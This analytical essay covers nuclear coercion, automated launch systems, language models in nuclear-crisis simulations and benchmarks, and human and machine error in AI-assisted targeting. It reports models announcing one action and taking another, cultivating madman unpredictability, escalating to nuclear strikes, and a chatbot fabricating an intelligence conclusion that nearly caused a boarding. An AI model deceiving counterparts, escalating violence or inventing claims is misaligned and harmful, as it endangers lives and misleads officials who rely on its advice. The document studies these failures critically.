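A threat can work even when the threatened outcome is uncertain. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. History News Network gives the example of two people on a cliff, one of whom will get a large prize as soon as the other gives in. Neither can believably threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But one can dance closer and closer to the edge, and the other then only has to believe that the dancer will accept a higher risk of slipping. In the payoff example, an invasion that brings nuclear war with probability *p* is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* to the attacker,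 which is negative once *p* exceeds about 9 per cent.

### The madman

A leader without such a machine can try to look like someone who would retaliate anyway. Schelling mentions that Daniel Ellsberg, then a young strategist, lectured in Boston in March 1959 on "The Political Uses of Madness". The idea is now associated with Richard Nixon, the US president from 1969 to 1974. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon spoke of a "Madman Theory" and wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons, but the war went on for years.

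Feigned madness can deter a rival only if it seems to depend on what the rival does. Schelling describes deterrence as giving the other side reason to believe that "our behavior will be determined by his behavior". A leader who seems likely to fly into a rage only if crossed gives a rival a reason not to cross him. Seeming to act at random, like the noisy drone that sometimes attacks a bus, gives the rival no such reason, because holding back would not make him safer.

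Suppose an attacker values nuclear war at −100, invading without nuclear war at 10, and staying out without nuclear war at 0. It thinks a mad defender will start a nuclear war with probability 35 per cent if it invades and 30 per cent if it stays out. Staying out is then worth −30 on average, while invading is worth 0.35 × (−100) + 0.65 × 10 = −28.5. The attacker does slightly better by invading, despite fearing the defender. A madman who wants to deter an invasion therefore has to be quite predictable about what will provoke him.

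He must also convince his rival, who may suspect that he is acting. A machine avoids this problem only if the rival believes that it exists, that someone has switched it on and that nobody will switch it off.

### Leaving the launch to a computer

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. Leaders can do something similar by making public threats, putting missiles on high alert or letting junior officers launch them, but in each case a person must still decide to fire. An automatic system removes that decision, and a computer will carry out a suicidal instruction unless its program prevents it.

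The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Dead Hand or Perimeter, though it was only partly automatic. Once someone activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand.

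On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors. A machine programmed to retaliate after such a warning would have started a war.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more believable in three survey experiments in Britain, first described in *Out of the Loop* (2025). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, people kept control of the launch, while in the other a computer would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

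The first experiment had 800 members of the public and the second about 1,060. The third had 117 members of parliament, each of whom read both versions. The table shows what the automated version changed:

| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought Russia more likely to carry out the threat | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No |
| Less willing to defy the threat | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 9 points |
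| Thought an accidental launch more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz included a sentence emphasising that the computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped it from the other two experiments, which may explain why the effect on willingness to defy the threat was less clear in the second. Even in the first, 42 to 47 per cent of people supported defying Putin.

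Puzzlingly, the politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, with a computer in charge, the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate or thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters. All the participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. In a real crisis this would be one of the main things in doubt, so the experiments probably show the threat at its most convincing.

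Russia's position is unclear. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France. But Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count Russia among seven nuclear powers that have made such a commitment "in some form".

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

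Officials may ask a language model for advice in a crisis, even though nobody has proposed giving one the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so it matters whether it would recommend threats, bluffs or feigned madness. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) reports a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

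Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The player with the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead ended the game.

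Payne also included accidents. Each nuclear action, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. Only the player who had the accident learned that it was accidental. At 10 per cent per action, a player who takes ten such actions has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

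The table leaves games between copies of the same model out of the win counts:

| | Actions that matched the announcement | Open-ended games won | Games with a deadline won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Payne calls Gemini "The Madman". It was the only model to invoke the "rationality of irrationality", strategists' phrase for gaining an advantage by seeming irrational, though GPT-5.2 wrote at least once that an accident had given it a "madman" window. In one game Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." But its unpredictability did not obviously help it. Its opponents rated its announcements "not credible" 21 per cent of the time, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for the others, and it won the fewest games. Twelve games are too few to show that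 unpredictability was the reason, though one would expect this result if opponents saw no connection between their own restraint and Gemini's.

Claude was more selective. When the stakes were low, it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but it usually went further than announced once it reached the nuclear options. It often threatened the enemy's cities but never attacked them.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. In its four open-ended games, it held back while its opponents advanced, and it lost all of them. It won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of these, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get an entire deposit of rare minerals. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

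GPT-5.2 ended up in full nuclear war twice, both times because of the accident rule. Once it chose a final nuclear warning, which the rule raised by one step. The other time it chose several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which the rule raised by three steps to an attack on cities. Payne wrongly states in some footnotes that the model chose full nuclear war. Gemini did choose it, by the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2.

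Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, not even the mildest, a symbolic gesture of restraint. The least aggressive action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions.

### Inherited strategy, role-play or the rules of the game

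Payne thinks the models' strategic reasoning probably comes from their training on human writing, including books on strategy. This is plausible because Cold War strategists wrote at length about credibility, escalation and feigned madness. But a model that recommends seeming irrational is applying a doctrine that people worked out deliberately, rather than inheriting a human failing such as panic. Payne suspects that the models used nuclear weapons so readily partly because they lacked the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

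Some of the irrationality came from Payne's briefing, which described the leader of one country, Beta, as "unpredictable", with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". When playing Beta, Gemini cited this style as a deliberate tool, and Claude also planned to exploit an unpredictable reputation. Payne answers that every model played both leaders and kept its own pattern of behaviour in either role. By his count, unpredictability served as a strategy in 29 per cent of Gemini's turns, 14 per cent of Claude's and none of GPT-5.2's, despite the "madman" remark. The briefing can therefore explain where the idea came from, but not why Gemini used it so much more than the others.

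The rules probably explain much of the refusal to concede. A player that conceded while its opponent advanced lost territory, and losing enough territory meant losing the game. The briefings also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, allies would defect if the leader backed down, and in another, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A person who wanted to win this game would also have had little reason to concede, though Payne finds the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". Real leaders can also strike private bargains, which was hard to do in Payne's game. In 1962, the United States secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement over Cuba.

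The effect of the deadlines is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2's late attacks resemble the risks people take to avoid a loss, a pattern Payne had looked for in his earlier study of prospect theory. But an opponent cannot retaliate against an attack on the last turn, so a losing player might as well gamble. Games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He suggests that fine-tuning on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a strong but not absolute preference for restraint, and says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

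No people played the game, so we can't tell whether they would have conceded more, bluffed less or used fewer nuclear weapons than the models did. Payne compares the models with theories of how leaders behave and with the historical record, which contains no nuclear attack by one nuclear power on another. It would help to have experienced officials play the same scenarios, to remove the leaders' biographies from some games, and to let both sides gain from a mutual withdrawal in others. A new study would also have to use different models, because newer ones have replaced all three that Payne tested.

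### Language models and human experts

An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did include people. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played simulated teams in the same scenario. The game had two rounds and 21 possible actions. In the first round, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned a response.

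GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the newer two to fire on Chinese vessels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets, but all three models also preferred to hold fire unless fired upon. Payne's summary of the study, that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, leaves out much of this.

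The models did not reproduce the differences between people. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when they were told to discuss the matter until they reached agreement. If Gemini's madness in Payne's game was role-play, newer models are either much better at staying in character or respond more to a leader's biography than to a label such as "pacifist".

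Some teams read that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others read that it was not, but this made no detectable difference to what the experts or the models recommended.

Lamparth and colleagues also cite research on earlier attempts by the US military to replace human players in war games with computer models. Play became more "rational" but also involved more use of nuclear weapons, so removing human irrationality has not always made the outcome of a war game safer.

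### The same question five times

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, published in August 2026, tests models' advice on single decisions instead of their play over many turns. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of three options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues varied the state and the wording to turn the scenarios into 9,514 questions, and asked each of eight models every question five times.

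No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Models appeared far less restrained in Payne's simulation, where 95 per cent of games reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or beyond. Part of the difference arises because Payne's figure counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions across both players. A 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to it in nearly half of such games. Payne's figure also includes some threats to destroy cities, as well as attacks. The rest of the difference may come from the rules, because no model in the benchmark gained territory by choosing the more aggressive answer.

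The country a model advised affected its answers more than pressure in the wording did. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

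The differences between countries could be a prejudice inherited from how people write about North Korea, or they could be accurate knowledge. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences a bias, because they have no neutral standard to measure them against, and no answers from human experts.

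But they could compare each model with itself. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and more than three quarters of its nuclear recommendations were on questions where it also recommended a non-nuclear option in other runs. This inconsistency would not help a government that wanted to seem dangerous if provoked, because the rival had done the same thing in every run and so could not have caused the change in answers.

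## Errors that come from designers, commanders and operators

A language model's inconsistent advice harms nobody until an official acts on it. People also write the software, collect the data, give the orders and approve the strikes for battlefield robots, so it can seem that these robots behave badly only because people do.

### Two readings of the claim

On one reading, the claim is trivial, because the machine could not have hit anything if people had not built it. This is true whether the cause was a cracked lens or a cruel order, and it would still be true if machines had many faults that no person shares.

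On a more substantial reading, the fault would not occur if the people involved made no mistakes. This could be false, so we can test it by asking whether a given incident would still have happened if the designers, labellers, commanders and operators had all done their jobs faultlessly.

The replacements have to be faultless but not omniscient. They should do what competent people could have done with the knowledge, methods and time available. If they knew in advance about every glint of sunlight and every odd-looking tractor, no fault would remain, and the claim would be trivial again.

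It also helps to apply the test separately to the machine's wrong output and to the harm. Malvisi (2026), in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, recounts that in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the warning system reported only five missiles, and Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the satellites' false detection. It is debatable whether better designers would have foreseen that, but the operators did not cause the false alarm, and one of them, Petrov, kept it from doing harm.

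Turing's remark about induction suggests that some errors will always survive the test. At a certain distance a tank and a tractor can produce the same blurred picture, and a recogniser trained on perfect labels will still get some of these wrong. The claim that machines err "only because people do" is therefore false as a general law, but this doesn't tell us how many real incidents it describes.

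When a human failing contributes to a machine's error, the machine may have copied the failing, as when a recognition system learns the prejudices of the people who labelled its training data. The machine may also have amplified an ordinary mistake by acting on it faster or more often than people could. Or people may have failed in a way they would not have without the machine.

### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

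Automation bias is the best-studied failing that machines cause in people. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that the output is wrong. People may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or take the wrong action because the machine recommended it.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in 1999. Students flew a simple simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, and some also had a computer that announced when something needed attention. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to announce an event, students with the computer noticed it 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those with only the gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed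 it about 65 per cent of the time.

Experienced operators can also trust a false warning over other evidence. In a related simulator study, airline pilots received a false engine-fire warning while their other instruments showed that the engine was normal. The pilots shut the engine down anyway, and most later remembered another sign of fire that had never appeared.

In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, participants briefly saw a series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then had to recall how one of the pictures had been marked and decide whether a simulated drone should fire a missile at that target. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in another, although the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. But the participants could no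 longer see the pictures, so anyone who was unsure had some reason to listen to a second opinion.

Deferring to a machine is often sensible. Suppose an operator classifies aircraft correctly 80 per cent of the time and a machine 95 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether an aircraft is hostile, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the machine is

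(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 83 per cent

An operator who always defers to the machine does well. But if jamming reduces the machine's accuracy to 50 per cent, the same calculation gives it a 20 per cent chance of being right in a disagreement, so an operator who keeps deferring will be wrong in four disagreements out of five. The habit was rational when it formed, but it becomes a bias if the operator ignores signs of the jamming. The students are a clearer case of bias, because they had gauges they knew were right.

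In a 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 people in nine countries classified aircraft with and without advice. People who knew least about artificial intelligence tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. If the same pattern holds in armed forces, giving many new users a short course could leave them with just enough knowledge to rely on it too much.

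### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can attack aircraft and missiles. Its crew either approves each launch or only supervises. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members, and on 2 April another destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between those dates, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot attacked the radar.

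The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the board of inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, not just the few that Iraq might have had. The battery lacked its communications equipment, so its crew could not get a wider picture of which aircraft were in the air. The crew had about a minute to decide, and its training had concentrated on reacting to threats rather than recognising false alarms. The Tornado also failed to answer the coded radio challenge by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, and the board thought that the aircraft's equipment for answering it had probably lost power.

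That last fault was an error of functioning. The designers made the criteria broad, the commanders put the battery to work without all its equipment, and the crew's training left them ready to believe their screen. People who made no mistakes would very probably have saved the Tornado by narrowing the criteria to the weapons Iraq had.

That is harder to say of Patriot friendly-fire incidents in general. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that up to 62 American and allied Patriot units had operated alongside 41,000 coalition flights. If every unit had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. No unit saw all the flights, though many saw the same aircraft repeatedly. In 2.5 million observations, a system that wrongly classified and attacked a friendly aircraft once in a million times would be expected to do so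 two or three times. No test before the war could have included enough flights to reveal such a rare fault.

The Board also criticised how people used the system. It operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air. The army had trained operators to trust the software, so their misplaced trust was a human failing that came from training and depended on the machine.

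Twenty-one years later, in December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* made a very similar mistake in the Red Sea. They fired two missiles at two American jets within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The crew had treated a friendly contact as an incoming cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's data link had failed for about three hours earlier that evening, and that the jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The navy's investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the identification system were working properly.

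The sailors on the *Vincennes* ignored a correct reading, whereas the *Gettysburg*'s crew relied on equipment that gave them incomplete information. A rule that sailors should trust their instruments more would have helped on the *Vincennes* but done harm on the *Gettysburg*.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army approved its lists for general use after a sample check found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the reporting, saying that officers often served as a "rubber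 stamp" for the system despite this known error rate.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour per name. If the 10 per cent rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and checking their sex would remove only the women among them.

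The Israeli military denied using a system to identify militants. It said the software helped analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that they had to examine each target independently. Nobody outside the military can say how often they did so, or how many people died because Lavender had marked them wrongly. The 10 per cent figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run interior security ministry, whom he did not regard as fighters. If so, the people who supplied the training data built a questionable definition of a militant into Lavender.

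According to the officers, people were responsible for several of the errors, which were of different kinds. The data contained the doubtful category, and the system copied it. The quick approvals were a failure of supervision, but "automation bias" describes them poorly because it means overestimating a machine. The officers' superiors had measured the system's error rate and accepted it, a decision that should be classed under orders.

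The officers also said that commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Those deaths were not caused by machine error, because the strikes would have killed neighbours and children even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone.

A system that infers membership from patterns in phone and other data will sometimes be wrong, and even faultless people would not have removed every wrong name. They could, however, have prevented much of the harm by investigating before anyone attacked. If reviewers independently caught 80 per cent of the errors, the error rate on the final list would fall from 10 per cent to a little over 2 per cent. But reviewing 37,000 people properly would have taken the army far longer, and speed was a major reason for having Lavender.

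### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), though other counts vary. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. By June he was saying that "Mistakes are made."

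The Pentagon's own report was almost finished by October, but Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections. The public knows its contents only from leaks, which agree on the main point. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database listed the school as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years.

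The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds details from the *Los Angeles Times* and other newspapers. So does 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the investigation.

| What went wrong | Where the fault lay | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| The database entry was years out of date | Data | The leaks agree |
| An analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a tool with no link to the target database | Design of the databases | Reported by The Decoder and 凤凰网 |
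| People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry | Supervision | Reported by The Decoder |
| Commanders may have skipped an optional check of the intelligence | Orders | Unclear |
| Some staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated information | Supervision or design | Disputed by Maven's maker, Palantir |

Accounts differ on whether anyone in the chain of command was warned. The Decoder reports that the 2019 note never reached commanders. Σγούρδου (2026), in *CNN: Το φονικό «λάθος» στη Μινάμπ*, relays a CNN report that American personnel ignored warnings about old entries in the database. Both could be true, since the note was about one building and the warnings were about the database in general.

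The software's part in this mistake is easy to overstate. Maven helped coordinate strikes on about 1,000 targets that day, as Keating notes, and the language model Claude was part of it, but no account shows that either system misidentified the school as a barracks. People could have noticed the mistake without advanced software, because commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

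Minab fits the claim about human mistakes best of all these cases. The software passed on a clerical error that people had made and then left uncorrected for years. If someone had copied the 2019 note into the right database, or looked at a recent picture, the missiles would almost certainly not have hit the school.

Scale made such an error more dangerous. Suppose one entry in 200 is out of date. A list of 20 targets will have no outdated entries about nine times in ten, while a list of 1,000 will have about five. At the same error rate, the longer list has more bad entries to find and leaves less time to check each target. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

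Repeated reviews give less protection than their number suggests. Three reviewers who each independently overlook an outdated entry one time in ten will all overlook it only once in a thousand times. But if all three work from the same old photograph, the second and third will find nothing the first missed. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments in Somalia with Maven, software that speeds up targeting, and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. The finding is a reasonable objection to promises of greater precision, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

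The legal dispute over Minab concerns how serious the human failure was. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The State Department replied that the report was not credible. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the building, but the crime in the passage he quotes is an indiscriminate attack. Both statements can be true if the planners meant to hit that building but did not bother to find out what it was.

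### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an American intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed the episode, citing four anonymous sources. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.

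Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's account that armed troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air before officials looked more closely at the report and found out how the analyst had produced it. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

CNN did not specify the real cargo or the ship's destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon and the analyst's command declined to comment. The published accounts also don't give the analyst's exact question. If the analyst asked whether the cargo *could* be nuclear, the chatbot may have affirmed the suggestion, as models trained to produce answers that raters like tend to do. If the analyst neutrally asked for a list of the cargo, the model made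 something up or misread a document with less prompting from the analyst.

In this case the test gives different results for the chatbot's false statement and for the harm. The false statement was the machine's error. Even people who made no mistakes could not have ruled it out, since no developer in 2026 could build a chatbot that never makes a false statement. But a careful analyst would have compared the conclusion with the manifest and the intercepts before reporting it, and no one would have sent troops.

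Keating says the episode appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. It probably is, though the sources do not show what the analyst noticed or ignored. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford University, told Keating that there were "bad intel officers" before AI too, who did not question where their information came from or pass on how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

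On her account, the machine amplified an old human failing, but the second use of AI may have added something new. Officers who read a clumsy, thinly sourced report can guess that its author was careless. A program that puts any content into the standard form removes those clues, so readers have less evidence for judging the report than if a bad analyst had written it alone. Officials stopped the boarding by asking how the report had been produced.

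### Who gets the blame

Investigators often attribute accidents to "human error", which can put the blame on an operator who had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator protects the system's designers from blame as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

Accident statistics make it easy to blame operators. Keating mentions that automation tends to reduce the total number of errors while raising the share attributed to people. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year, and investigators attribute 60 to equipment and 40 to operators. Engineers then improve the equipment until it causes only 10. Investigators now attribute 40 of the 50 accidents to operators, or 80 per cent instead of 40, though the operators are no more careless than before. If the new equipment leaves them with nothing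 to do but watch a screen, some of those 40 accidents may be the fault of whoever designed that job.

The inquiry into the *Gettysburg* called the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that he could have prevented the incident (The Washington Times, 2025). That may well be right, because other people in the strike group saw that the contact was friendly. But he was working with tracks marked "unknown" and equipment that his crew wrongly believed to be sound, and disciplining him would not repair a faulty data link. Similarly, a person who has 20 seconds to approve a target can be blamed for the decision later but may have little control over it. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than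 humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Blaming the machine protects the people responsible for intelligence, staffing and the use of AI. After the leaks about Minab, Erfan (2026) ran the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The article itself lists outdated intelligence, old satellite pictures and staff cuts alongside overreliance on AI, which is also something people do. A reader who stopped at the headline would think a computer had chosen the school, and would not ask why the office responsible for protecting civilians had lost its staff.

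Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He has some interest in defending the programme, but the officers who planned the first day of the war still chose how many targets to strike and how long to spend checking each one.

A spokesperson for Palantir, Maven's supplier, said the company was responsible neither for the underlying data nor for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If some of Central Command's staff did expect Maven to flag old data, each side believed the check was the other's job. In that case, the mistake was partly the buyer's and partly the seller's, because they should have agreed who would do the check in the contract, or at the latest in training.

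If a designer leaves out a warning about outdated entries and a commander skips the check, each may have been able to prevent the same deaths, and both can be fully to blame. To decide whether they are, an investigator has to know what each of them knew and how much time they had. That is difficult when the report stays secret. CNN quoted an official who said that Central Command had "locked down the investigation", and the standard intelligence review had not begun by July.

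Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. This should help, but how much depends on whether staff keep checking targets themselves. Suppose a target list contains 100 outdated entries, of which careful staff would find 80 and the new software 90. If both check the list and their oversights are independent, about two entries will get through, compared with ten if the staff stop checking because the software does it for them.

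## Predicting what an autonomous weapon will do

Anyone who has to check an autonomous weapon's work, or choose where to send it, needs some idea of where it will go wrong. If it fails as soldiers do, a commander can draw on what armies know about soldiers, who tire at night, shoot early when afraid and see what they expect to see. If it has inherited its makers' failings, knowing about the makers is more useful. For example, an inspector who learns that the people who labelled its training images expected to find insurgents can guess that it will mistake pipes in pick-up trucks for weapons. If it fails in ways of its own, neither kind of knowledge helps, and somebody has to test that particular weapon.

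Experience with people helps us predict what others will do because people are so alike. A recruit who can tell a tank from a tractor in ten photographs can almost certainly do it in snow, at dusk or when the tank is on its side, and no army tests recruits on each of these. An image-recognition program may get ten thousand photographs right and still fail on an overturned tank if its training pictures included none. Training machines to copy people only partly solves this problem, since even Maia, a chess network trained on human games, matched little more than half of players' moves.

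### Repeatable, reliable and foreseeable

People who ask for a "predictable" weapon may want any of three things:

- A *repeatable* weapon gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
- A *reliable* weapon does its task well across the whole range of conditions in which an army will use it.
- A *foreseeable* weapon is one whose actions and effects a commander can anticipate, at least roughly, before switching it on.

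Most target recognisers are repeatable, because their parameters stop changing when training ends. If an engineer feeds in the same picture a thousand times, the recogniser will return the same score for "tank", say 0.93, every time. But a flying camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. Half a second later the drone has moved ten metres and a shadow has shifted, and the recogniser may return 0.31 for the same vehicle. It is still repeatable, but it isn't reliable, and a commander could not have foreseen either score. Turing's small program for the Manchester computer was an extreme example of behaviour that is repeatable but not foreseeable.

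A weapon can also be repeatable and reliable without being foreseeable. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report by Arthur Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may have done well in every test, but the people who launch it don't know what is in the tunnels, so they cannot know exactly what it will do there.

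Holland Michel distinguishes technical predictability, which is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in tests, from operational predictability, which is how well people can anticipate its individual actions. Every autonomous system is operationally unpredictable to some degree, because people build such systems to deal with situations that nobody has spelled out in advance. Even a landmine is unpredictable in this sense, since the person who buries it cannot know who will set it off. The uncertainty tends to grow with longer missions and more complex surroundings.

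Conversely, a commander can foresee the effects of a weapon that never does the same thing twice. Two shells from an old howitzer will land in different places even if the crew aims identically. But the gunners may know from experience that half the shells fall within 100 metres of the aiming point and almost none beyond 400, so the commander can decide whether a school 300 metres from that point is too close. Similarly, a robot that made random errors at a known rate might be easier to use lawfully than one that never varied but whose failures nobody had measured.

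### Failures that would surprise a soldier

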